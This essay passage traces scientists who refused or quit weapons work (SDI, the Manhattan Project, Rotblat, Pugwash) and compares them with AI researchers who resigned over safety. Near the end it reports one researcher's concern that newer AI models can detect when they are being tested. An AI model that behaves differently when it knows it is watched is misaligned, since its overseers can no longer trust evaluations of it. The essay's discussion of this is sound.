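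John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was more combative. In a letter that summer, McCarthy (1985) wrote that SDI's opponents had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure". In a draft headed *Computing for SDI* (1985), he argued that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, and Parnas, who argued mainly from engineering experience, had not shown that the task was impossible in principle. McCarthy also thought that simulated battles could be more complex and more stressful than a real attack. This reply is weaker because the simulator's builders must guess at the enemy's weapons, just as the programmers do. If both groups guess wrong in the same way, the software could pass every simulated test and still fail in a real attack.

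Much of the disagreement was about what the system was for. Parnas took literally Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons obsolete. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he argued that the United States could not give up deterrence if it did not trust its shield. But Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, complained that physicists thought the aim was a "perfect defense", when his office wanted a better way to deter war. A defence that stopped only some missiles might still protect American missile silos, because an attacker could not count on destroying them all. Parnas's argument does not rule this out, but such a system would have fallen far short of the aim Reagan had presented to the public.

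### "It is good for my laboratory"

Several people told Parnas that they knew the software could not be built but wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for some good research. In the last of his essays, he asked whether it was honest for researchers to take money the public had offered in a hope they did not share. He said he was no expert on moral questions and left this one open.

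He argued instead that SDI was a poor way to pay for research. He had watched the Navy spend millions of dollars on a computer design with no technical merit, and had seen expensive reports go unused. In his experience, most of the officials who chose projects had neither done successful research nor built large systems, so they relied on advice from people they knew. Nobody on his own panel had built real battle-management software, and every member stood to profit if the programme continued. He thought any good research SDI was funding would be useful well beyond missile defence, so scientists and engineers could do it in an ordinary research programme.

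This is a good argument for a government deciding how to spend its money, but it is less help to a researcher whose only offer of funding is from SDI. Charles, in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, described a Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, for whom SDI was simply a way to pay for his work on growing semiconductor crystals. To persuade someone like Shealy to refuse, Parnas needed to answer the moral question he had set aside.

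Parnas was blunter in a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*. He said that scientists who knew Reagan's shield was not real had repeatedly told him "it is good for my laboratory", and that old friends had written to him that any way of getting more research money was legitimate. He now said he had left the panel because the public was being misled and he did not want to take part in a fraud. This was an objection to his own participation, though in deceiving people rather than killing them.

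Parnas had expected to lose all his military contracts immediately, and was surprised that he did not. By 1987 he no longer wanted US military contracts, but he still did not rule out all weapons work. He would refuse to work on nuclear weapons for any country, but he agreed with Einstein that refusing other weapons work could sometimes put the world in the hands of its worst enemies.

### The campus pledge

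The pledge began as a response to the way SDI recruited universities. In June 1985 Paul Gray, the president of MIT, publicly objected to claims by James Ionson, who ran SDI's science and technology office. According to Gray, Ionson had told university researchers in March that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" to the programme and influence Congress to give it more money. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* quotes Gray as saying that MIT would not be used as a political instrument. Ionson later told Charles that it was "absolute garbage" to suggest that his office had been set up partly to win support on campuses.

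At Cornell, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, had been campaigning against SDI grants since May. In mid-June they began circulating a petition among the faculty. They argued that the programme's "political acceptance" depended on individual scientists agreeing to take part, and asked colleagues to refuse its money. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, started a similar petition, and the organisers later merged the two. The American Physical Society reproduces an abridged version of the merged text, in which the signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They also wrote that researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to a programme of dubious scientific validity.

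Wiener had refused a request because his paper could help someone build a missile. Signers of the pledge would turn down money even for harmless research, because they thought taking it amounted to endorsing the program. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that every application would signal support to Congress, whatever disclaimers came with it. For scientists who refuse on these grounds, it matters less that someone else can do the work. If Cornell's engineers turned the money down, the program would lose the use of Cornell's name even if another laboratory grew the same crystals.

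The pledge spread quickly among physicists. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 members of the Illinois physics faculty had signed, according to Physics Today. In October, The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and that a majority of the physics faculty at 12 of them and a third of Harvard's physicists had signed. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that 75 per cent in physics and 60 per cent in mathematics had signed at Princeton. By 13 May 1986, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments. That autumn, The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'* put the total at nearly 7,000, including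 almost 60 per cent of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments. Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reported that a British version had been signed by 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments it had reached by early November. These totals come from the organisers.

Computer scientists wrote their own refusals. Clark Thompson, then an assistant professor at Berkeley, circulated the *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, which he signed with seven others, including Manuel Blum and Richard Karp.

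Engineers were harder to persuade, at least at Illinois. At Cornell, the director of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Those most likely to take part worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, which were closer to what a missile defence would need than most university physics. Worden, defending SDI, similarly believed that only a small percentage of the country's technical and engineering people had signed, and noted that very little SDI research was basic research.

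### A technical objection

Sheldon Glashow, a Harvard physicist, told Physics Today that physicists found the idea of a foolproof missile defence more insulting to their scientific judgement than to their moral sensibilities. This technical objection gave the signers an authority that Wiener lacked when he wrote about killing civilians, because physicists know more than most politicians about whether a laser can destroy a missile. But someone who refuses only because a weapon will not work has to reconsider if it starts to look feasible, as Bethe did in 1951.

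Few signers can have relied on that objection alone, since the pledge also called the programme dangerous. The Berkeley statement explains that even a defence too weak to protect the population could be dangerous, because it would encourage the other side to build more missiles to overwhelm it and both sides to compete in missile defences.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the APS directory, because a petition cannot show what people who didn't sign think. Physics Today reported that 54 per cent thought SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent did not. They opposed deploying it by 62 per cent to 23, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 per cent to 21. Many physicists therefore approved of the kind of research that the pledge asked them to refuse. Someone could consistently hold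 both views by thinking the research reasonable but the programme around it misleading. Even so, the signatures probably reflected physicists' views on deploying a shield better than their views on studying one.

### Refusing together

A physicist who left Los Alamos acted alone and could hardly tell anyone why. People who signed the pledge did so openly, alongside colleagues in the same building, and gave up only money they had not yet received. They kept their jobs and could apply for funding elsewhere, although the Pentagon controlled a growing share of research money.

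Refusing was harder for staff at government and industrial laboratories. They had little say over where their funding came from, and for some, a pledge to refuse SDI work would have been close to a promise to resign. In *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), they instead asked Congress to limit SDI to a scale suitable for exploratory research. The Christian Science Monitor reported that more than 2,000 people had signed by October.

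Refusing as a group also put pressure on people who disagreed. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep concern about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues to turn down its money. At Cornell, some opponents first wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but dropped the idea. The university's vice-president for research thought they had realised it would set a dangerous precedent. The pledge left each researcher free to decide. In *Discursive Choices*, the historian Rebecca Slayton argues that the boycotters chose their language to challenge military research at universities while staying in line with existing institutions.

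### What officials and Congress did

Some officials treated criticism as disloyalty. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defence, told a Senate committee in July 1985 that he had little interest in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims, "even for basic research". Two SDI officials due to speak at an APS session in April 1986 did not appear. Worden said the session had looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI".

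Supporters of SDI also organised, and about 90 scientists joined the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World. Its acting chairman was the physicist Frederick Seitz, who had appeared with Bethe on the 1950 radio programme. The members argued that it was unscientific to oppose SDI so early in its development.

Kogut told The Christian Science Monitor that he hoped to slow SDI's growth so that Congress would have time to reassess it and then scrap it. Congress did give SDI less than the administration wanted, but it had started doing so before the pledge existed. It cut $400 million from the request in 1984, and by July 1985, when the petitions had only just begun to circulate, Mohr expected a further cut of at least $700 million. Members who later wanted larger cuts had many reasons besides the boycott, including arms-control treaties and a 1987 APS study, which found that it would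 take at least ten years of research to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could work. A congressional aide who worked on SDI said around then that support for it had become very thin, but he could not tell how much of this was due to the boycott.

There is also no good evidence that the programme ran short of researchers. Ionson's office received about 3,000 inquiries from scientists in 1985. Physics Today noted that SDI and the rest of the Pentagon were funding a growing share of physics research even as more scientists signed the boycott. An SDI spokesman said in 1987 that the boycott had had no impact. The programme's director, General James Abrahamson, had been more candid a year earlier, when he said that the campaign was having a lot of impact and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side. He was talking about support, which the organisers had set out to deny him.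 Nobody ever built the system, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, but the boycott was one of many pressures on it.

The pledge made it harder for officials to claim that scientists supported SDI, and other groups took up its argument. Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that members of the American Mathematical Society voted by 57 per cent not to lend SDI "a spurious scientific legitimacy". The most direct result was at Cornell, where, according to Physics Today, the campaign led the university to require applicants for SDI money to state in writing that Cornell did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use its name for publicity.

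## Did withdrawing change what was built?

The physicists who boycotted missile-defence money took some prestige from the programme, but they do not seem to have left it short of researchers. Most earlier refusals were of weapons that others built anyway. Those refusals were not necessarily failures, because a refusal may slow a project or influence other people, and it leaves the scientist free to do something else, possibly for decades.

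### How much time a refusal costs

Judging by what the participants reported, these refusals delayed the weapons projects only slightly. Los Alamos tested its plutonium bomb 204 days after Rotblat sailed for Britain. Wiener admitted that his refusal was a formality, and Bethe's testimony implies that his absence in early 1950 hardly slowed the hydrogen bomb. Rasetti's refusal, however, probably hurt the Montreal team.

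A rough formula shows why one person's departure usually matters so little. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real project. Suppose a team has $T$ days of work left, and one member accounts for a share $s$ of its progress. That member leaves, and a replacement starts at once who is $r$ times as productive. The team now works at $1-s(1-r)$ of its old speed. When $s$ is small, the remaining work takes about

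$$\frac{T}{1-s(1-r)}\approx T\,[1+s(1-r)]$$

days, so that

$$\text{delay}\approx s\times(1-r)\times T$$

If one of 400 equal contributors, who does 0.25 per cent of the work, leaves with two years (730 days) remaining and the replacement is 80 per cent as productive, the delay is $0.0025\times0.2\times730=0.365$ days, or about nine hours. If a leading scientist who accounts for 5 per cent of the progress leaves and the replacement is half as productive, the delay is $0.05\times0.5\times730$, or about 18 days.

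Leaving early matters more than leaving late. Los Alamos opened a little over two years before the first test, so someone who refused to go there at the start withdrew with more time left before the test ($T$) than Rotblat did. If Rotblat had been one of 400 equal contributors and nobody had replaced him, his departure would have delayed the project by about twelve hours.

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. If the whole schedule had slipped by 18 days in 1945, the United States would have bombed Hiroshima on 24 August instead of 6 August. Historians disagree about how much the bombs hastened the surrender, so they would also disagree about whether the war would have ended by then.

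### What the formula leaves out

The formula is based on steady progress, but in early 1950 work on the hydrogen bomb was stalled for lack of a design. Bethe's share of progress would have been close to zero whether or not he joined the work. A year later, whoever supplied the missing idea accounted for a very large share.

The formula also assumes that the project already exists. In his Nobel lecture, reprinted in Portside's *The Manhattan Project Scientist Who Quit*, Rotblat quoted Lord Zuckerman, for many years the British government's chief scientific adviser. Zuckerman thought that new warheads usually began as a proposal from "the man in the laboratory", and that commanders in the field were not driving the arms race. If he was right, a scientist who never makes the proposal may prevent more than a scientist who turns down a post on a project that is already funded and staffed. Szilard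 and Rotblat each proposed work on a bomb in 1939, when very few people were doing so. Even then they were replaceable, since Frisch and Peierls soon took up the same problem in Birmingham.

The replacement may come from another weapons project, which the refusal then slows too, or from a hospital, which loses a member of staff. She may also be better at the job or keener on it than the person who refused. Then $r$ is greater than one and the delay is negative, so the refusal speeds the work up. Wiener warned of this sort of danger in 1948, saying that suppressing the new techniques would leave them to the most irresponsible engineers. If several organisations are racing, as AI labs are, slowing one of them may not slow the technology.

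The largest omission is probably that one resignation can lead to others. Suppose that 20 people who each do 0.25 per cent of the work leave together with two years to go. If their replacements are 80 per cent as productive, the delay is about a week. But 20 departures may use up the good candidates, and if the replacements are only 20 per cent as productive, the delay grows to about a month. Refusals can therefore reinforce one another, an effect missed by considering each resignation separately.

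Szilard seems to have understood this before the war. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, had employed Szilard at Oxford. Lindemann recalled in a 1945 letter to General Groves, reproduced in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, that Szilard had advocated an agreement among scientists not to help with any lethal use of nuclear chain reactions. By the summer of 1939 Szilard was urging Roosevelt to act instead, presumably because no such agreement could bind physicists in Germany.

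Scientists can also lose more by refusing when many others refuse too. Dissent's *Arms and the Man*, a Cold War essay, explains that military agencies subsidised most jobs in science, directly or indirectly. If many scientists had refused such work, they would have had to leave science because there were too few civilian posts. The signers of the 1980s pledge avoided most of this problem by giving up money from only one programme.

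### "Someone else will do it"

The two factors in the formula correspond to two common excuses. A person can say that his share is too small to matter, which is a claim about $s$, or that someone else would do the job anyway, which is a claim about $r$. The philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguished these excuses in a paper, and one of his main examples was a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons while admitting that it would be better if his country did no such research.

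Glover (1975) answered the first excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can tell himself that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person should count his fraction of the total, even if it is too small for anyone to perceive. He made an exception for outcomes with an all-or-nothing threshold, such as an election. The date on which a laboratory finishes a bomb is a matter of degree, so on this principle a difference of nine hours counts in full.

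The second excuse is harder to answer because when a chemist turns down a post, someone else fills it, whereas the beans a bandit would have taken stay on the plates if he stays at home.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams designed the case of George, a chemist offered a job in weapons research, to make this excuse as strong as possible. The older chemist who offers the job is alarmed by the zeal of the man who would take it if George refused, so $r$ is greater than one in the formula. Williams did not dispute the calculation. He considered whether George's guilt could change the result, and decided that a consistent utilitarian could give it little or no weight, because feeling guilty about taking the job is irrational if taking it is right.

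Williams still thought the utilitarian answer was wrong. He objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, George's duty depends on his rival's plans. If the rival were lazy, George could refuse, but because the rival is keen, George must help make weapons. Williams found it absurd to demand that a man set aside a conviction on which he has built his life whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best results. The man's actions would then be determined by everyone's aims rather than by his own convictions, and Williams called this an attack on his integrity.

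Williams did not think that integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier will kill all twenty. Williams supposed that Jim should probably shoot, though he denied that this was obvious. He left open why the two cases differ, but asked how much it matters that Jim's captives are real people in front of him, while other potential victims may be hypothetical, distant or not yet born. By that measure, a physicist at Los Alamos in 1945 was somewhat closer to Jim's position than George was, because people were dying in the Pacific every day. Scientists who stayed to end the war were making this kind of argument.

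Glover replied to Williams that people who keep their hands clean often leave others worse off. He doubted that setting a feeling aside destroys anyone's integrity. Someone may feel revulsion at experiments on animals, consider what medicine has gained from them, and decide that the revulsion was exaggerated. An atheist brought up to go to church may feel the same guilt as a believer about lying in bed on a Sunday. A strong feeling is therefore not necessarily a good guide to what one should do.

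He also thought that people confuse judging an act with judging the person who does it. If Jim said that he could not bring himself to shoot, he would be showing a fine trait that was too strong in him. One can likewise admire Rotblat or Wiener without concluding that another scientist should do what they did.

Glover thought that the side effects of refusing a weapons job were often good enough to justify refusing. The scientist could look for more useful research, whereas a rival who cared less about usefulness might not have done anything as valuable with his time. Refusing on principle could also lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, if only slightly. If the scientist took the job, the candidates who missed out would only complain about the shortage of posts. He could still campaign against such research, but most people would think him a hypocrite. He could also take the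 job in order to do it badly, working just hard enough to avoid dismissal, but Glover thought that someone who lived with such a deception every day would find it hard to keep deception out of the rest of his life.

Small acts could also start what Glover called a spiral, in which each person who joins makes the next more likely to join. For instance, voters desert a party that keeps losing, and it then loses more heavily. But spirals are hard to rely on because hardly anyone can tell in advance where one will begin. A physicist who signed the missile-defence pledge in its first week could not have known whether it would reach sixty departments or fail.

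These arguments depend on the circumstances, and Glover conceded that they can fail. He imagined a scientist with little standing in his field, a large family, little money and hardly any prospect of other work. For him, the side effects might not be enough to justify refusing the job. George's situation is nearly the same, so the two philosophers disagree about him, although they would give many better-placed scientists the same advice.

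Glover's view also has a practical difficulty, which he raised himself. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises it, people who accepted the view would rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour with specious arguments that it made no difference. Part of his answer was that a moral view may be correct even if it would be better not to spread it. That doesn't help much here, because a scientist who wants a job has a strong motive to overestimate how good his replacement would be, and he will rarely find out whether he was right.

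### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit (leaving an organisation one objects to) from voice (complaining to try to change it). Rotblat chose exit, but he was ordered to conceal his reasons, so he could not combine it with voice. The main attempts at voice in 1945 came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), by June work there had slowed and the scientists were thinking about the future, while Los Alamos was racing to finish.

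On 1 June a government advisory group, the Interim Committee, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When this news reached Chicago, the Nobel laureate James Franck formed a committee of seven to consider the question. Its members included Szilard and Seaborg. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the text, and the committee finished it on 11 June.

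*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued almost entirely from consequences. The committee thought the basic science could not stay secret, and that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.) Having more bombs than an enemy would not protect American cities from a surprise attack, so safety depended on an international agreement. But other countries would hardly trust a nation that had prepared such a weapon in secret and released it without warning. The committee therefore wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States might later use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved. Even someone with no hope of an agreement had a reason to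 delay revealing the bomb, because revealing it would start the arms race.

The committee also recalled that scientists had worked so fast because they feared Germany could build the weapon and would have no scruples about using it. A military censor inked out the next sentence.

Franck took the document to Washington the next day. An aide falsely told him that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the document. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that he and his colleagues were surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". On 16 June a panel consisting of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and the physicist Ernest Lawrence reported that it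 could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

Szilard tried a petition next. He sent an early version to colleagues at other sites, reminding them in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* that many people condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis. He toned down his demands over several drafts to gain signatures. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he accepted that the war might in some circumstances force the country to use atomic bombs. He asked Truman not to allow it unless the Allies had published their detailed terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Seventy people in Chicago signed, including Szilard. The petition is dated 17 July, the day after the test in New Mexico.

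The petition never reached Truman. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how Groves insisted that it go through official channels, so it went from Compton to an Army officer and then to Groves. He did not send it to Stimson's office until August, when an assistant filed it. The Army stopped people from circulating it at Oak Ridge. Teller was supposed to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it, and Teller later said he was ashamed of giving way.

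Scientists in Chicago were less united than the petition might suggest. According to Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*, Groves polled them and found that only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in the most effective military way. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender. Officials could still say that 87 per cent favoured some military use. Atomic Archive calls this claim manipulation, but "military demonstration" was vague enough to cover an attack on a real target.

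Protest from inside the project therefore failed in 1945 as completely as leaving had in 1944, at least as a way of changing what happened to Japan. Such protest is stronger when the people making it could leave and would be missed, and the 1945 effort may have failed partly because the scientists had lost that bargaining power. In 1943 the physicists at MIT had won a civilian laboratory because Oppenheimer needed them and they could refuse to join it. The 1945 petition contained no threat to stop work. Such a threat from Chicago would probably have carried little weight anyway, because work there was slowing down and the first bombs were almost ready.

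Speaking up was also no safer than leaving. On the day Szilard wrote his cover letter, Groves asked Lindemann about his 1943 conversation with Szilard, hoping to find that Szilard had given away secrets. Lindemann replied that Szilard had been discreet "to the point of brusqueness". Two later lists divide the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online with notes on its signers, thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials used the lists for retaliation. Few signers continued in weapons work after the war, because many could not get a security clearance and others did not want one.

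The scientists had more success once they could speak in public. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which many of them thought would give the military control of nuclear research. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes how young scientists from the wartime laboratories formed a national federation, lobbied Congress and helped to defeat the bill by December. They then supported Senator Brian McMahon's bill for civilian control, which became law in August 1946 with amendments they disliked. They did not get the international control they wanted most, and by 1950 suspicion of Communists and lack of money had more or less ended the movement. Most of these scientists had stayed on the project until the bombs fell. Their lobbying helped to put the American weapons programme under civilian control, but the civilian commission went on to build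 the hydrogen bomb.

### What Rotblat did next

Rotblat's influence came mostly from his work after 1950, when he had moved to St Bartholomew's Hospital. There he studied the use of linear accelerators in radiotherapy and, with his colleague Patricia Lindop, the effects of high doses of radiation on living tissue. This was useful work of the kind Glover had in mind, and it prepared him for the controversy that made him well known.

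On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and radioactive fallout landed on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Eisenhower administration was trying to keep even the word "thermonuclear" out of public discussion, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*. Rotblat calculated that the bomb was far dirtier than the public had been led to believe, and he published an analysis in 1955. It was so dirty because it had three stages. An atomic explosion set off fusion, and neutrons from the fusion split a large amount of more uranium, which produced most of the fallout. His *Nature* obituary, reprinted by Portside, says that he horrified people in government by making this public.

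Soviet scientists also read Rotblat's work. In *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb* (August 1955), Emanuel worked out the three-stage design from fallout data, using a figure from one of Rotblat's articles for the power of the first stage. The paper survives in the archive of a Soviet weapons institute. It does not show that Rotblat told Soviet designers anything they badly needed, but this use of his work is awkward because he had gone into medicine partly to control how other people applied it.

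He was not the only one to raise the alarm, and scientists did not need to have left Los Alamos to see the danger or publish on it. Time's *Science How Fatal Is the Fail Out* reports on Ralph Lapp's article about the hydrogen bomb's radioactive after-effects. Lapp was still working on the Manhattan Project in July 1945 and had signed Szilard's petition. Sir John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research establishment, joined the debate from the government's side. Cockcroft's *Radiological Hazards* (1955), published in *Nature*, reports that a hydrogen bomb produced 100 to 1,000 times as much radioactive material as an atomic bomb.

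The fallout work brought Rotblat together with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. The Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* says Russell was interested in Rotblat's research on the biological effects of radiation. Soon afterwards Russell drafted a warning that nuclear war could end the human race, and Einstein agreed to sign it shortly before he died. The warning was published in July 1955 as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, and Rotblat was one of its 11 signatories.

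The manifesto led to a 1957 meeting in the Canadian village of Pugwash between scientists from both sides of the Cold War. More than 300 conferences and workshops followed under the Pugwash name. Rotblat was secretary-general until 1973 and president from 1988 to 1997. He also helped found Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and a peace research institute in Stockholm.

It is difficult to say how much Pugwash achieved. In the *Nature* obituary, Sally Milne and Robert Hinde wrote that it kept communication open during the Cold War and helped to lay the foundation for important arms-control treaties, but they did not say which treaties or what the meetings contributed to them. Portside labels the piece a Pugwash obituary, so it is hardly independent. Pugwash's influence is also hard to trace because participants spoke as individuals and nobody could attribute their remarks, which made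 frank discussion easier but left few records of who had persuaded whom. An idea first aired at Pugwash may well have reached negotiators, but it is just as plausible that governments wanted the treaties for their own reasons.

In 1995 the Nobel committee divided the Peace Prize equally between Rotblat and Pugwash. *Retrospective* (Holdren, 2005) quotes the citation, which honours their efforts to reduce the part played by nuclear arms and eventually to eliminate them. In his lecture, Rotblat calculated that some 15,000 warheads would remain even after the latest US-Russian treaty took effect, and complained that Cold War thinking had persisted after the Cold War ended.

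### Did his influence depend on having left?

Writers who admire Rotblat disagree about this, though most don't argue for their view. Physics World's *A remarkable legacy* (2008) treats his resignation as the decision that shaped the rest of his life. The reviewer of Brown's biography in Times Higher Education attributed his greatness to his leading role in Pugwash. The Ikeda Center's profile, *Joseph Rotblat*, calls it significant that someone from the "inside" went on to work for the bomb's abolition, but he would have been just as much an insider if he had stayed until August 1945.

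The dates also count against the idea that Rotblat's influence depended on his resignation. He did not publish his reasons for leaving until 1985, thirty years after the manifesto and twelve years after his first long term at Pugwash ended. Some colleagues may have heard the story privately, but it cannot have been the basis of his public reputation in the 1950s. Russell needed someone who understood fallout. Rotblat had gained that knowledge by moving into medicine, which he did after Hiroshima, against Chadwick's wishes, and several years after he left New Mexico.

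Leaving may even have hindered Rotblat. The spying allegations followed him from Los Alamos, and the United States did not let him in until 1964, which probably made it harder to organise meetings between American and Soviet scientists. People who had stayed built similar careers. Rabinowitch edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from its early days until he died in 1973, and Bethe spent decades arguing for arms control. The traits that made Rotblat uneasy in 1944 probably also made him a campaigner later. If so, he would probably have campaigned after Hiroshima even if he had spent the previous eight months at Los Alamos.

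Rotblat's resignation probably mattered most near the end of his life, when he asked other scientists to examine their own work. In his 1995 Nobel lecture he proposed guidelines for ethical conduct, perhaps as a voluntary oath like the one doctors take. He thought this would help young scientists most. He also wanted whistle-blowing to become part of a scientist's ethos. If enough scientists swore an oath, they could become harder to replace, though a voluntary one will mainly attract those who would have refused anyway. By Glover's reasoning, such an appeal comes better from someone who has refused, and by then Rotblat's story was well known.

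When Rotblat addressed whether any scientist should work on weapons of mass destruction, he cited Bethe rather than his own departure. He read out Bethe's whole appeal to scientists to stop, and introduced Bethe as the most senior surviving member of the Manhattan Project.

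## Which AI researchers have left or refused work for comparable reasons?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Two days later, in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted his resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023. That count includes people who gave up very different things. One had left Google to speak freely, others did safety work that they thought their employer neglected, and those who signed the mass statement were still employees at the time.

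The most important distinction for a comparison with weapons scientists is whether someone gave up capabilities work or safety work. When a safety researcher resigns, the company can keep building at the same speed, with one fewer person trying to make the result safe. Rotblat did not face this problem, because nobody at Los Alamos had the job of keeping the finished bomb from harming people.

### Leaving an employer

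Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 to talk about the risks without having to consider the company's interests. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton had believed that general AI was decades away but was now shortening that estimate, and he put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. He was 75 and had done his most influential work long before, so his leaving can hardly have slowed Google down. In the 1980s he had left the United States because he disapproved of military funding of AI, a decision closer to Wiener's.

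Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can. OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Unlike Rotblat, who obeyed an order to keep quiet, Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox described the agreements that May, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises.

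Two more people left OpenAI that May. Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling superintelligence, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", then went to Anthropic to do similar work. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left amid disputes over safety and within weeks had started his own company to build superintelligence. Both men objected to how OpenAI was developing AI, but neither left the field.

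The departures of February 2026 are even harder to group. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counted at least four in a week and identified ethical concerns as a common theme. But two of the four were xAI co-founders who posted friendly farewells, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, implied that he had pushed them out.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril" from AI and other connected crises. He wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, and planned to study poetry. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he did not specify why he was leaving. His letter suggests that he found it hard to live by his values at the company, which is a reason about his own participation, though a vague one.

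Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI two days later in a New York Times essay, gave a much more specific reason. The company was putting advertisements into ChatGPT. Users had confided in it to an unprecedented degree, and she feared it could manipulate them. OpenAI said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence answers, but Hitzig expected the need for revenue to weaken those promises. Her objection concerned privacy and commerce, and did not depend on believing that AI could kill anyone.

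### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, by contrast, had spent three years on pretraining, which is capabilities work, and left because he thought it might end in human extinction. He is the closest parallel to Rotblat among the people who have resigned publicly.

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent most of his three years in AI at OpenAI. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He had known about the danger of AI since school, where he came across the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to the profile *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). In the same profile, a former colleague described him as a "normal researcher".

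Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be careful. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes another post, in which he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately".

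He was not exposing any particular misconduct, though newspapers called him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that people at the company were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pressing on. He found the newer models harder to check because they could detect when someone was testing them.

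Rotblat left when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, whereas Coxon left while the AI race was at its most intense, because he expected it to make even careful people skip steps. Whether that is a good reason to leave depends on the race argument.

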